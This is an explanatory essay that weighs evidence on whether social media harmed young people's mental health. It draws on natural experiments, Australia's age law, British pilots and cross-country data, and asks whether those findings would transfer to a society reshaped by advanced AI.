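A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's circumstances and not others' for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Facebook created one when it opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years.

The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched these dates to a national survey of students' health. As an invented example, suppose the share of students with depression rose from 25% to 28% at a college that had just received Facebook, and from 25% to 26% at one that was still waiting. The first college would probably have had the same 1-point rise without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. Using real data from hundreds of colleges, the economists found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health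 by about 0.085 standard deviations.

The colleges that got Facebook early were more selective than the later ones, but the method compares changes, so a constant difference like this does not affect the result. A different explanation would require something else that harmed students and reached each college at about the same time as Facebook, which is hard to imagine.

The study also avoids two weaknesses of the trials. Students answered a general health survey without knowing that anyone would use it to study Facebook, and their classmates joined at the same time as they did. But the study is dated, because Facebook in 2005 was a website students visited on a computer, with no endless feed of videos chosen by an algorithm. The result is good evidence that a social network can slightly worsen college students' mental health, but it doesn't directly estimate TikTok's effect on 13-year-olds.

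### Australia's age limit

Australia seemed likely to provide a much better test. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no fines.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed adolescents just before the law took effect and again about three months later, when 408 of them replied. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using at least one restricted platform, most through their own accounts. The most common age check they encountered was a request to state their age.

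To isolate the effect of the law, Barnes and colleagues compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be nearly identical except in whether the law applies to them, so a jump in social media use at the 16th birthday would suggest that the law had worked. This method needs many people close to the cut-off, but the main comparison had only 49 on one side and 38 on the other. The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with an interval that ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result is compatible with almost any effect. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 points, which would have been very large.

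The simple before-and-after figures are a little more informative. Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over, so the younger group's use fell by 18 percentage points relative to the older group's. On the platforms the law restricts, daily use fell by 12 points in the younger group and 4 in the older one, a relative fall of only 8. The law should have had its clearest effect on those platforms, so the 18-point fall is probably partly chance.

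Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, ran a separate survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15. *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, since children can watch YouTube without an account or use someone else's. Among those who still had accounts, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

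Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, but the law had too little effect on their social media use to show whether social media was the problem. Suppose that giving up social media improves a child's well-being by 0.2 SD, about what the trials found for young adults. If 4.4% of children gave it up, average well-being would rise by 0.044 × 0.2, or about 0.009 SD. A researcher would need about 200,000 children in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference. Even if quitting improved a child's well-being by a full standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.044 SD.

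Likewise, if Australian teenagers had become much happier by March 2026, a four-point fall in social media use could hardly have been the reason. The trial whose control group cut down almost as much as the treatment group had the same problem on a smaller scale. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that health benefits are unlikely when use has barely changed.

eSafety plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That would concentrate on the children whose lives did change, but it would give up the main advantage of a natural experiment. A child who keeps an account may be a keener user or have more relaxed parents, and either could affect well-being.

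The early results test the law as companies have applied it. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* quotes the researcher Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote that legislating a restriction "is not the same as enforcing one". Stricter checks can change behaviour. Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30% to 50% in access to pornographic sites after Britain required age checks for them. A similar fall in social media use would make Australia a far better test of what happens when people cut back.

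Later rounds of the evaluation may also be more useful because they will include outcomes that do not depend on how children say they feel. Researchers will follow the children for two years, and eSafety will link their answers to school test results and records of medical care and prescriptions.

### Britain's pilots

The British government paid for a smaller study of teenagers aged 13 to 17. For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026*, the research company Savanta interviewed 309 young people and their parents, then asked most of the families to try one of three restrictions during May. One group of teenagers had 15 minutes a day on each app, another had no access between 9pm and 7am, a third deleted the apps, and a fourth changed nothing.

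Many of the teenagers said they slept better, concentrated more and spent more time with their families. They often described a bad first week, with irritability and arguments at home, followed by greater calm. The withdrawal theory predicts this pattern, and here the same people described both stages. But they were looking back at the end of the month, and the half-term holiday and good weather could also have improved their mood.

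Savanta did not design the study to show cause and effect. The families had volunteered, their preferences influenced which group they joined, nobody monitored the phones, and some families switched to a different restriction when they could not manage their first one. The government announced a ban for under-16s on 15 June without waiting for the results, which it published a month later.

The pilots are more useful for explaining how cutting down can hurt. Teenagers said they missed out on plans friends made in Snapchat groups, and felt left out because nobody else had to stop. Savanta warns that they felt this way because their friends were still using social media, so it may not happen under a general ban. An upcoming randomised trial led by Born in Bradford, a health research programme in the north of England, will restrict social media for entire school classes rather than individual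 pupils.

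## Moving from effects on individuals to changes in a society

Even if young adults do feel about 0.2 standard deviations better after cutting back on social media for a few weeks, as the trials suggest, we can't infer from this whether social media made a whole generation less happy, or by how much. When nearly everyone takes up a technology at once, its effect on a society can be much larger or much smaller than its effect on one person.

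### Two questions about social media

Haidt and Rausch separate these issues in their chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), a yearly study of how people around the world rate their lives. Their "product safety question" is whether social media is reasonably safe for children and adolescents. Their "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed in many Western countries.

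A product can be unsafe without explaining a trend. Garden pools are dangerous for toddlers, but they can explain a rise in drownings only if there are more pools than before, or if pools have become more dangerous.

Haidt and Rausch conclude that social media is not safe, and they offer seven lines of evidence:

1. Surveys of young people. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished that TikTok had never been invented, compared with 15% for YouTube.
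2. Surveys of parents, teachers and clinicians. Meta questioned more than 1,000 clinicians, and 81% said social media makes their patients' anxiety disorders worse.
3. Company documents. In 2022, staff at Snap knew of about 10,000 user reports a month of sextortion, a form of blackmail with sexual images.
4. Surveys taken at one moment. British 14-year-olds who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.
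5. Studies that follow the same people over time, including those in which heavier use came before more depressive symptoms.
6. Trials in which people cut down. Meta ran one in 2020, and people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness.
7. Natural experiments. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived, most of all among the young.

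They ask readers to apply the civil court standard and decide whether social media is more likely than not to be unsafe. They argue that making a child wait for an account does little harm, while wrongly declaring the product safe could harm millions. This argument is sensible for a regulator, but it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence about what caused a past trend, where wrongly accepting a cause is not obviously less harmful than wrongly rejecting it.

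### From millions harmed to a trend

Haidt and Rausch move from whether social media is safe to whether it caused the historical decline in mental health by estimating how many people it harms. They assume that 90% of the 43 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use it, or about 39 million. If 10% of these users use it compulsively, that is nearly 4 million people. If 45% lose sleep because of it, as American teenagers report, that is 17.5 million. They estimate that social media probably harms more than ten million people a year in total, and argue that harm on this scale makes it likely that social media caused a substantial part of the decline.

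Some of the calculations are imprecise. In an internal survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to all 39 million users and get 5.7 million, but 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million. The survey also didn't cover 10-year-olds or 19-year-olds.

The larger problem is that a count of victims doesn't show whether the number has changed. If bullies moved from playgrounds to phones, millions of children could suffer online bullying without any rise in the number of bullied children. An explanation of a national trend also has to include benefits as well as harms, because a national average reflects both. When judging safety, Haidt and Rausch set aside the 52% of American teenagers who say social media makes them feel more accepted or supported, because a product can help many people and still be unsafe.

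Of the seven lines of evidence, natural experiments come closest to answering the historical question, because they compare whole communities before and after a change. But most of them track the spread of broadband, which brought games and streaming as well as social media. Haidt and Rausch also cite an American study of broadband expansion from 2000 to 2008 that found better health and fewer suicides. Its researchers thought the main reason was that local economies had improved.

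### Small shifts and clinical thresholds

A small average effect can produce many new cases of illness. Suppose scores on a depression questionnaire follow a bell curve and 10% of people score above the clinical threshold, which puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, the threshold is only 1.18 SD above the new average, and 11.9% of people score above it. Among 43 million adolescents, the increase amounts to about 800,000 more cases.

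The same shift may explain little of a large trend. Everyone's score would have to rise by about 0.44 SD for the rate to double from 10% to 20%. A shift of 0.1 SD would account for 1.9 of the 10 extra percentage points, or about a fifth.

Haidt and Rausch do a similar calculation with a well-being scale that has an average of 51 and an SD of 7. Researchers have treated scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression, and on a bell curve about 7.7% of people score that low. An improvement of 0.22 SD, the average they take from trials, would cut this to about 5.0%. From this, they estimate that two weeks of reduced use could lower depression among young adults by roughly a third.

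A post on the blog Replication Index calls this extrapolation absurd. It objects that the trials were short, the volunteers were college-aged, and one person's quitting may not show what happens when everyone quits. The result is also sensitive to the effect size. With the 0.06 SD that Allcott's team found for six weeks without Facebook, the rate would fall from 7.7% to 6.8%, a reduction of about a ninth. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* gave 17.5% for a worldwide cut, about half of Haidt and Rausch's figure.

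All these calculations depend on who is affected. In each row below, the average score worsens by 0.1 SD, and 10% of people start above the threshold.

| Who gets worse | Share above the threshold afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.1 SD | 11.9% |
| A random tenth of people, by 1 SD | 12.9% |
| The tenth just below the threshold, by 1 SD | 20% |
| The tenth with the best scores, by 1 SD | 10% |

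An average effect of 0.1 SD could double the number of cases or leave it unchanged. Trials that report only averages cannot show which happened.

### Why a trial can miss a social effect

Some critics of Haidt argue that if social media had caused the decline, trials would find larger effects. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) replies that the trials test a different change from the one Haidt describes. They usually ask people who have used social media for years to stop for a few weeks while their friends keep using it. Haidt's claim is about teenagers who joined social media and used it for years, along with nearly everyone they knew.

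Felton thinks the most important difference is scale. Write a student's depression score as Y(her choice, everyone else's choice). A trial that changes one student at a time estimates

Y(quit, others stay) − Y(stay, others stay).

If the whole group gave up social media, the effect on her would be

Y(quit, others quit) − Y(stay, others stay).

Suppose lower scores are better, and Alice scores 20 when her whole school uses social media, 19 if she alone quits, and 15 if everyone quits. A trial comparing students who quit with students who didn't would find a benefit of 1 point, although social media makes her score 5 points worse. It would miss the other 4 points because students in both groups are still surrounded by users.

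Felton describes several ways this could happen. Alice's friends may show her posts, their low mood may spread to her, or they may make plans in an app she has left. News outlets may also publish more alarming stories because people share them online. He compares her to someone who gives up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, though he stresses that he isn't equating the harm of social media with that of smoking.

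The effect on a whole group can also be smaller than the effect on one person. If Alice alone quits, she may study more and enjoy overtaking her classmates, but that pleasure disappears if they all study more too. Felton himself notes that widespread use may push companies to remove harmful content, which would offset some of the damage.

He concludes that existing trials provide little evidence against Haidt's account, even if the effects they find are small. He doesn't endorse the account, and he thinks economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too. His argument should also make Haidt's supporters more cautious. Haidt and Rausch take an effect from trials, apply it to a population, and argue that group effects and the sensitivity of puberty make the true effect larger. They may be right, but they need separate evidence that other people's use is harmful before they can treat the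 trial result as a minimum.

The best way to get that evidence is to assign whole groups to quit, as the planned trial of school classes in Bradford will do. Felton cites one such trial, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which gave suggestive evidence that the benefit per person is larger when groups quit together, but only about a third of the other group members complied. Their trial appears to be the Indonesian experiment that Yaputra (2026) describes in *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health*, with 1,502 social media users from 30 provincial capitals.

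Another chapter of the *World Happiness Report* looks for the same pattern in 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. It finds that internet use was good for people whose peers used social media little, and became more harmful as their peers used it more. It uses differences in local internet speed to isolate the effect of internet use. This method works only if speed affects well-being in no other way, which is doubtful if fast connections also bring jobs.

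### Products people use because others do

A product has network effects when each person's reason to use it depends on how many others do. For example, a messaging app is useless until other people join, and it becomes hard to avoid once all of a person's friends have it. People may then keep using a product they wish did not exist, a situation economists have called a product trap.

*Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) describes a study of American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

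These figures imply a large cost to people who stay off a platform while others use it. Compared with everyone using TikTok, leaving alone is $59 worse for the average student, and leaving together is $28 better. A student who is off TikTok is therefore $87 a month better off if her classmates are off it too. For Instagram, the difference is $57. In a trial that removes one student at a time, this cost makes quitting look less beneficial than it would be if everyone quit.

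The exact sums are not very reliable. In Sunstein's own national survey, the typical Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but wanted $99 to give it up. People often demand about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but a ratio of 20 to 1 is highly unusual. Still, reluctance to lose what they already have cannot explain why students would pay to be rid of TikTok.

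People may also value things that questions about mood don't capture. In the first Allcott trial, those who had left Facebook for a month felt better, yet they typically wanted $86 to stay off for another month, down from $100 before they started. Sunstein suggests they might accept a little more anxiety in exchange for news and contact with friends. They might also have set the second figure by adjusting the first. So the research on product traps helps explain why people stay on platforms that may make them unhappy, but it doesn't measure how much depression those platforms have caused.

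### The same use, different trends

If social media harms young people everywhere, their well-being should have fallen wherever they took it up, unless something else offset the damage. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares how people under 25 rated their lives, from 0 to 10, in 2006–2011 and 2020–2025. Few young people had social media on a smartphone in the earlier period, but nearly all used social media by 2022.

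| Countries | Change in average rating, under-25s | Used social media in the past 30 days, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | −0.81 | 96% |
| United Kingdom and Ireland | −0.42 | Nearly 100% |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | 96% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90% |

Hours of use also explain little of the differences between countries. American teenagers spend somewhat more time online than British and Irish ones, but this accounts for only 8% of the difference in decline among girls and 5% among boys. Across 47 countries, the correlation between teenagers' average hours on social media and the happiness of young people relative to adults was 0.07. With so few countries, the 95% interval is about −0.22 to 0.35, so a modest harmful link, which would appear as a negative correlation, is still possible.

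Language does not fully explain the pattern. In a comparison over slightly different years, young people's ratings fell by 0.81 points in Switzerland, more than in Australia or New Zealand, and by 0.67 in Norway, more than in Britain or Ireland. Within Canada, the decline was smaller in French-speaking Quebec. That could mean English-language content does some of the harm, but the large differences among English-speaking countries suggest that other causes contribute too.

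Haidt and Rausch point to evidence of a wider decline. Between 2015 and 2018, the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds in the PISA survey fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly only in South Korea. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. These figures cover younger people and a shorter period than the table, so they could both be right. A decline in so many countries is consistent with smartphones being the cause, but also with any other worldwide cause.

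Another reply is that people use social media differently. In a Mexican survey of about 31,000 people, those who used WhatsApp and Facebook more often were more satisfied with their lives, while frequent users of X, Instagram and TikTok generally had more negative emotions and mental health problems. The same number of hours could do more harm in one country than in another, depending on which platforms people use. But the survey findings are correlations, and people with many friends may both send more messages and enjoy life more. Helliwell and colleagues also found stronger links between social media use and low well-being in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but concluded that these differences don't account for the large declines there.

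Other changes may also hide the harm. Suppose social media lowered young people's ratings by 0.3 points in every country. Comparing countries would then show no link, because the effect would be the same everywhere. But something else would have to explain the remaining 0.5 points of the decline in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and a gain of nearly 0.6 points in Latin America.

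Nobody has yet identified that other cause. One candidate is a weak sense of belonging at school. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging was four times as large as the gap between light and heavy users of social media. But weak belonging can explain a decline only if it has become more common, and unhappiness may itself make girls feel that they don't belong. The *World Happiness Report* concludes that heavy social media use is "an important part of the explanation" in some countries, but doesn't say how large a part.

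There may be no single correct way to divide the decline between its causes. Felton notes that two causes can strengthen each other. If social media harmed only teenagers who were already anxious about money, removing either social media or the money worries would prevent the harm, so 100% of the decline could be attributed to each cause.

CSMaP's *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a plan for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their social media use for two weeks. The experiment may at least show whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and democratic strength. Most participants' friends will presumably keep using social media as before, so the experiment may still miss the effects of other people's use.

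### Questions to ask

Anyone who infers a change in society from effects on individuals should be able to answer these questions, whether the subject is social media or AI.

1. Is the number of people affected rising? If a million people depend emotionally on chatbots, we need to know how many of them would otherwise have depended on something equally bad for them.

2. How large would the effect have to be? If a rate of illness doubles from 10% to 20% and only half the population uses the technology, the average user's score has to worsen by about 0.76 SD, assuming that all users are affected equally.

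3. Who is affected? A modest effect on people who are already close to illness can create more cases than a large effect on people who are doing well.

4. Did the study change one person or a whole group? A student who is the only one in his class with an AI tutor may come top, but the whole class cannot come top when everyone has one.

5. What happens to people who stay out? If employers expect everyone to work at the speed of AI, a worker who avoids it will still feel its effects.

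6. Did places with similar use change in similar ways? If they didn't, the writer should say what differed between them, and then check that explanation in countries that did not suggest it.

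## Asking whether the cause would still operate after advanced AI

Young people in Latin America and the United States use social media to a similar extent, yet their average ratings of their own lives have moved in opposite directions. So even if social media made young Americans less happy, we could not assume it did the same in Mexico. A forecast about life after advanced AI requires a larger assumption, that the cause would still operate in a society that does not exist yet. Researchers use the term "transfer" when they ask whether a cause found in one population or period has the same effect in another. They have mostly studied transfer in medicine and economics, but their methods also apply to foreshadowing claims.

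### Comparing the steps of a mechanism

Some moulds that grow on food produce poisons called aflatoxins, which caused cancer in rats but not in mice in experiments. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. A randomized trial in humans would have been unethical, so researchers had to work out whether humans are more like rats or mice.

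The philosopher Daniel Steel made this his main example in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about extrapolation. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, describes how researchers compared the way each species breaks the poison down. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second only mice neutralised the poison very effectively, so rats were the better guide to humans. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers learn the steps from cause to effect in one population, then check the other at the steps where the two are most likely to differ.

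The method has to avoid what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats are a good model for humans, researchers seem to need to know already how the poison acts in humans, in which case they don't need the rats. Steel answers that a few well-chosen comparisons can be enough. If every effect of the poison passes through one late stage, and that stage works the same way in both species, researchers don't need to compare the earlier stages. Khosrowi (2019) notes in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle.

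We can apply the same method to the argument that social media algorithms keep anxious users scrolling and that AGI will do so even more effectively. People will probably still attend to threats after advanced AI, but how companies earn money and how software chooses posts could easily change. A company can only affect the user through what appears on her screen, so a sceptic could accept that AI companies will compete for attention and still ask whether people will have assistants that remove upsetting posts before they see them.

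Khosrowi points out that the aflatoxin case was easier than most forecasts. People had already eaten the poison and some had cancer, so researchers were explaining something they could observe. It is harder to predict the effect of something a population has never experienced. His example is insecticide-treated bed nets, which prevent malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them as fishing nets. If nobody has handed out nets in a region, statistics from that region can't show what people there will do with them.

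He suggests testing as much of the mechanism as possible, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking local people how they would use a net. The first suggestion works for AI, since researchers could give some people an assistant that filters their feed and see whether they scroll less. Asking people is less promising, because a 15-year-old has little idea how he would spend his days at 40 if he had never needed a job.

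Extrapolation sometimes succeeds anyway. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, reports that American officials tested several kinds of auction in laboratories before selling broadcasting licences in 1994, and that the real auction went as they expected. But those officials also wrote the rules of the real auction, so they could make it resemble the experiment. Governments may be able to exert some similar control over AI, for example by deciding what AI companions are allowed to do. A forecaster who relies on that control is predicting what governments will do as well as what the technology will do.

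### A formula for transfer

When researchers know how an effect differs between groups, they can sometimes calculate its size in a new population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York has an older population. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

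*x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is the age group. do(*x*) means that researchers set the treatment themselves, rather than observing people who chose it. *P* is a probability in Los Angeles, and *P*\* is a probability in New York. So P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome among treated people of a given age in Los Angeles, and P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age. We multiply these two numbers for each age group, and Σ_z adds up the results. The left-hand side is the chance of the outcome in New York if everyone there had the treatment.

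To find the size of an effect, we do this once with the treatment and once without it, then subtract. For averages, the result equals the sum of each group's effect multiplied by that group's share of the new population.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose heavy social media use lowers well-being by 0.30 SD among people with few obligations such as a job, classes or children, and by 0.05 SD among everyone else. Suppose also that 20% of people have few obligations today, and that 80% will after advanced AI takes over most work.

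- Today: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 SD
- After advanced AI: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25 SD

The average harm becomes two and a half times as large, although neither group has become more sensitive to social media. This is about the best form a foreshadowing claim can take, because the forecaster has said what will change (the sizes of the groups) and what will stay the same (the effect within each group). A clear assumption is worth asking for because it invites criticism, which Pearl and Bareinboim remark is also why researchers would rather list threats to a conclusion than state the assumptions behind it.

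The formula also requires that the treatment does not change which group people belong to. If heavy use causes some people to drop out of classes or lose their jobs, it moves them into the group with few obligations, and the calculation needs different weights.

### Two ways the calculation can fail

The effect within a group may change. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the trial in Los Angeles records people's language skill instead of their age. The treatment's effect depends on age, not language skill, but older people speak the language better. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will typically differ in age, so the treatment will affect them differently. Matching the two cities on language skill would then give the wrong answer.

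"Few obligations" could be a stand-in of this kind. Many people with few obligations today have lost a job or are too ill to work. Suppose half the people with few obligations are short of money and heavy use lowers their well-being by 0.55 SD, while the other half are comfortable and lose only 0.05 SD, so the group's average is still 0.30. If advanced AI makes a society rich and the society shares the money, everyone with few obligations will resemble the comfortable half. The average harm across the population would then fall from 0.10 SD to 0.05, instead of rising to 0.25. The same trial result fits both forecasts, so a forecaster has to find out why people with few obligations are more vulnerable.

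The effect could also grow. Someone who is out of work today may scroll on a weekday afternoon because all her friends are busy, so scrolling takes away little time she could have spent with them. If her friends were free too, the same hours online could replace time with them.

The other failure occurs when nobody today resembles the future group. No large population has grown up expecting that they and everyone they know will never need a job. Suppose such people make up 50% of the future population, while 30% have few obligations in the way some people do today, and 20% are busy. If the harm is 0.30 SD for those with few obligations and 0.05 SD for the busy, these two groups contribute 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10 SD of harm to the population average. If the effect on the new group could be anything from a harm of 0.5 SD to a benefit of 0.5 SD, the overall effect could be anything from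 a harm of 0.35 SD to a benefit of 0.15 SD. A larger survey of today's teenagers would hardly narrow that range.

Pearl and Bareinboim accept that findings from one population can't be transferred to another if every mechanism might differ. Advanced AI probably won't change people that much. They will still need sleep, and most will presumably still mind when their friends leave them out. A claim that relies on needs like these is more likely to remain true than one that relies on how companies earn money in 2026.

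### Lucas's critique

Even if people stay the same, they may act differently once they see that their situation has changed. In the 1970s, many economists believed that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that this relationship depended on what people expected. If a government adopted inflation as a policy, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the old relationship would no longer hold.

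One of his examples is how much people spend when their income rises. He uses Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of the income they expect to last and save most of a windfall. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they spend 90% of lasting income, and that half of the variation in people's incomes is lasting. In the data, spending will then rise by 45 cents for each extra dollar of income (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45). Now suppose a reform makes incomes steadier, so that nine tenths of the variation is lasting. The figure becomes 81 cents (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), even though people still spend the same share of lasting income, and an economist who still used 45 cents would be badly wrong.

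A teenager who puts her phone away to study is also acting on an expectation, in her case that good marks lead to a good job. If she stops believing that, earlier surveys of how students like her spent their evenings will be a poor guide to how she spends hers.

Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of the economic models of his day and expected them to improve, but he denied that this success was evidence about what would happen under new rules. Similarly, someone who has correctly predicted phone use every year since 2015 has not shown that they can predict it after advanced AI. Lucas also thought that people usually adapt slowly, so today's statistical relationships may remain useful for forecasting during the first few years of a large change.

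Steel calls a change of this kind "structure-altering", and Russo connects the idea to Lucas. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, rich and poor both gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they preferred renting machines to hiring labourers. Wages declined, and so did the feasts and harvest bonuses that wealthy farmers had used to secure workers for the following year. A forecast based on the first good harvests would have missed this. The example gives a reason to doubt that AI would leave social customs alone, because the landowners' generosity had depended on needing other people's labour.

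Lucas's remedy was to build models on things more basic than people's current habits. According to Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), he meant tastes, technology and limits on resources. This helps less with advanced AI than with a change in tax policy, because advanced AI is itself a change in technology and would loosen many of the limits on resources. People who grow up with AI may also have different tastes.

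### What advanced AI might change

Four conditions seem especially likely to affect today's trends in screen use and career uncertainty.

If most people no longer need to earn a living, they will have more time for screens and less reason to go to bed on time, which would strengthen any harm from heavy use. But the harm would weaken if people now scroll mainly because they are tired from work or worried about money. More teenagers might also leave the question about their future job blank, but a blank answer would no longer predict trouble, since the OECD's evidence of trouble is largely lower earnings and time out of work. Career uncertainty could even become an advantage if a teenager who had spent years preparing for one profession found it harder to adjust than a classmate who had never chosen.

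The effect of screens also depends on who designs the products and why. If companies still sell attention, better AI will help them hold it, and today's trend will probably intensify. But AI also makes software cheaper to write. A school or a group of parents might commission a network that shows only messages from friends and stops when there are no more. This would weaken the link between being online and being unhappy if enough people switched, but cheaper software alone doesn't get a whole college to leave TikTok at the same time.

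AI may give people better help with choices and self-control. An assistant could block an app at bedtime, or arrange for a whole class to leave a platform on the same day. It could also tell an undecided student which jobs suit her and which are disappearing. If such help works, both trends might reverse. This depends on whom the assistant serves, because a company that earns money from a feed has little reason to offer a good tool for escaping it. People also have to want the help, and someone who ignores her phone's time limit may also ignore one set by an AI assistant.

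Rapid change would probably make most harms worse at first, since parents, schools and regulators need time to notice a problem and respond. It also shortens the life of any particular product, so evidence about endless video feeds will matter less if something quite different replaces them within three years. Rapid change should also make people more uncertain about their careers, and reasonably so, because a detailed plan for age 30 is less useful when jobs change every few years.

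Most of these changes could make things better or worse, so the claim that "AI will make this worse" is incomplete until the writer says which changes she expects. For example, she might predict that people will lose their jobs, their income will be secure, and advertising will still pay for their entertainment. Someone who disagrees can then object to one of those three assumptions.

### Forecasts of meaning and of its loss

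Forecasters who disagree about life after advanced AI often make different assumptions about these conditions. In the July 2026 talk where he predicted a long stretch of leisure, Cowen said that people would first have "a surfeit of meaning". He thinks they will have to rebuild nearly every institution, from think tanks to governments, and that the work will leave them exhausted rather than bored. He expects no mass unemployment, and thinks gathering data for AI systems could become one of the largest sectors of the economy. But he also thinks about two thirds of the well-educated professionals who now succeed by following the rules could lose their position within 20 to 25 years.

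In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman, a philosopher, considers a more complete change, in which machines do all the work that anyone needs. He writes that the prospect fills him with dread about once a week, but he rejects the view that such a world would be worse overall. He argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and that love, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for what people lost. He compares his feelings to the grief of old people in an Italian valley whose dialects are dying out. They mourn the dialects but don't want to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal.

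*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic. It argues that free time does not create purpose, and that people have to learn a demanding activity in a community that takes it seriously, preferably when they are young. The essay calls this "formation" and predicts that without it, people will fill their free time with screens and anxious busyness. It notes that the share of American adults who read a book for pleasure fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022, and that the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023.

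| | Cowen | Lederman | *What Will We Do?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for human work | Plenty remains | None remains | Machines do much of it better and more cheaply |
| Speed | More than two years, probably less than 40 | The argument does not depend on it | One or two decades |
| Who struggles most | Professionals who follow established paths | Adults who built their identity on work | People who never learned a serious pursuit |
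| Present evidence | Longer retirement, and his own busier life | A culture that prizes work and discovery | Low and falling interest in reading, among other pursuits |

Cowen and Lederman mostly describe different periods, so they disagree less than they seem to. Cowen says people might play the flute and pet sheep "in some very distant future", while Lederman starts from a world in which machines have already taken over. Cowen's surplus of meaning lasts only while people are still useful. He expects people to stay useful for a long time, partly because institutions change slowly. By his account, Americans took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He also thinks people will want human advisers even where AI gives better advice. If he is wrong on both counts, the period in which people are still useful could be short.

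Cowen's comparison with retirement is also hard to apply to younger people, because today's retirees typically have decades of work behind them and most of their friends stop working at about the same age. Longer retirement is reasonable evidence about a 60-year-old who stops work a few years early because of AI, but much weaker evidence about a 25-year-old who never starts. His evidence that AI makes life fuller comes largely from enthusiasts, including himself and his audience at Google DeepMind. He expects many more people to become enthusiasts, but those who take up AI only to keep their jobs may find it exhausting and not meaningful.

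Lederman dreads a world without work. He thinks he would struggle in it because his culture taught him to be proud of useful work, but that children who grow up without that lesson will cope. His dread is therefore weak evidence that such a world would be bad for the people born into it. He also assumes the best case, in which everyone's needs are met. When a reader objected that many people might be worrying about food and shelter instead, he agreed that this was the more important problem and said he had set it aside to ask whether life would be good if those needs were met.

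Lederman and *What Will We Do?* disagree mainly about children. Both think that upbringing determines how well people cope without work. Lederman expects the next generation to learn what it needs from the world it grows up in, while *What Will We Do?* warns that schools may go on preparing children for jobs that no longer exist. Its author, who runs an organisation that teaches through Socratic dialogue, cites research in which attitudes to reading formed by late adolescence explained a third of the variation in adults' reading 40 years later. A lasting trait such as curiosity could account for some of that link. One commenter replied that schools already try to develop more than job skills, through sport and lessons in social and emotional skills. The essay also concedes that it would be hard to supply good mentors to billions of people.

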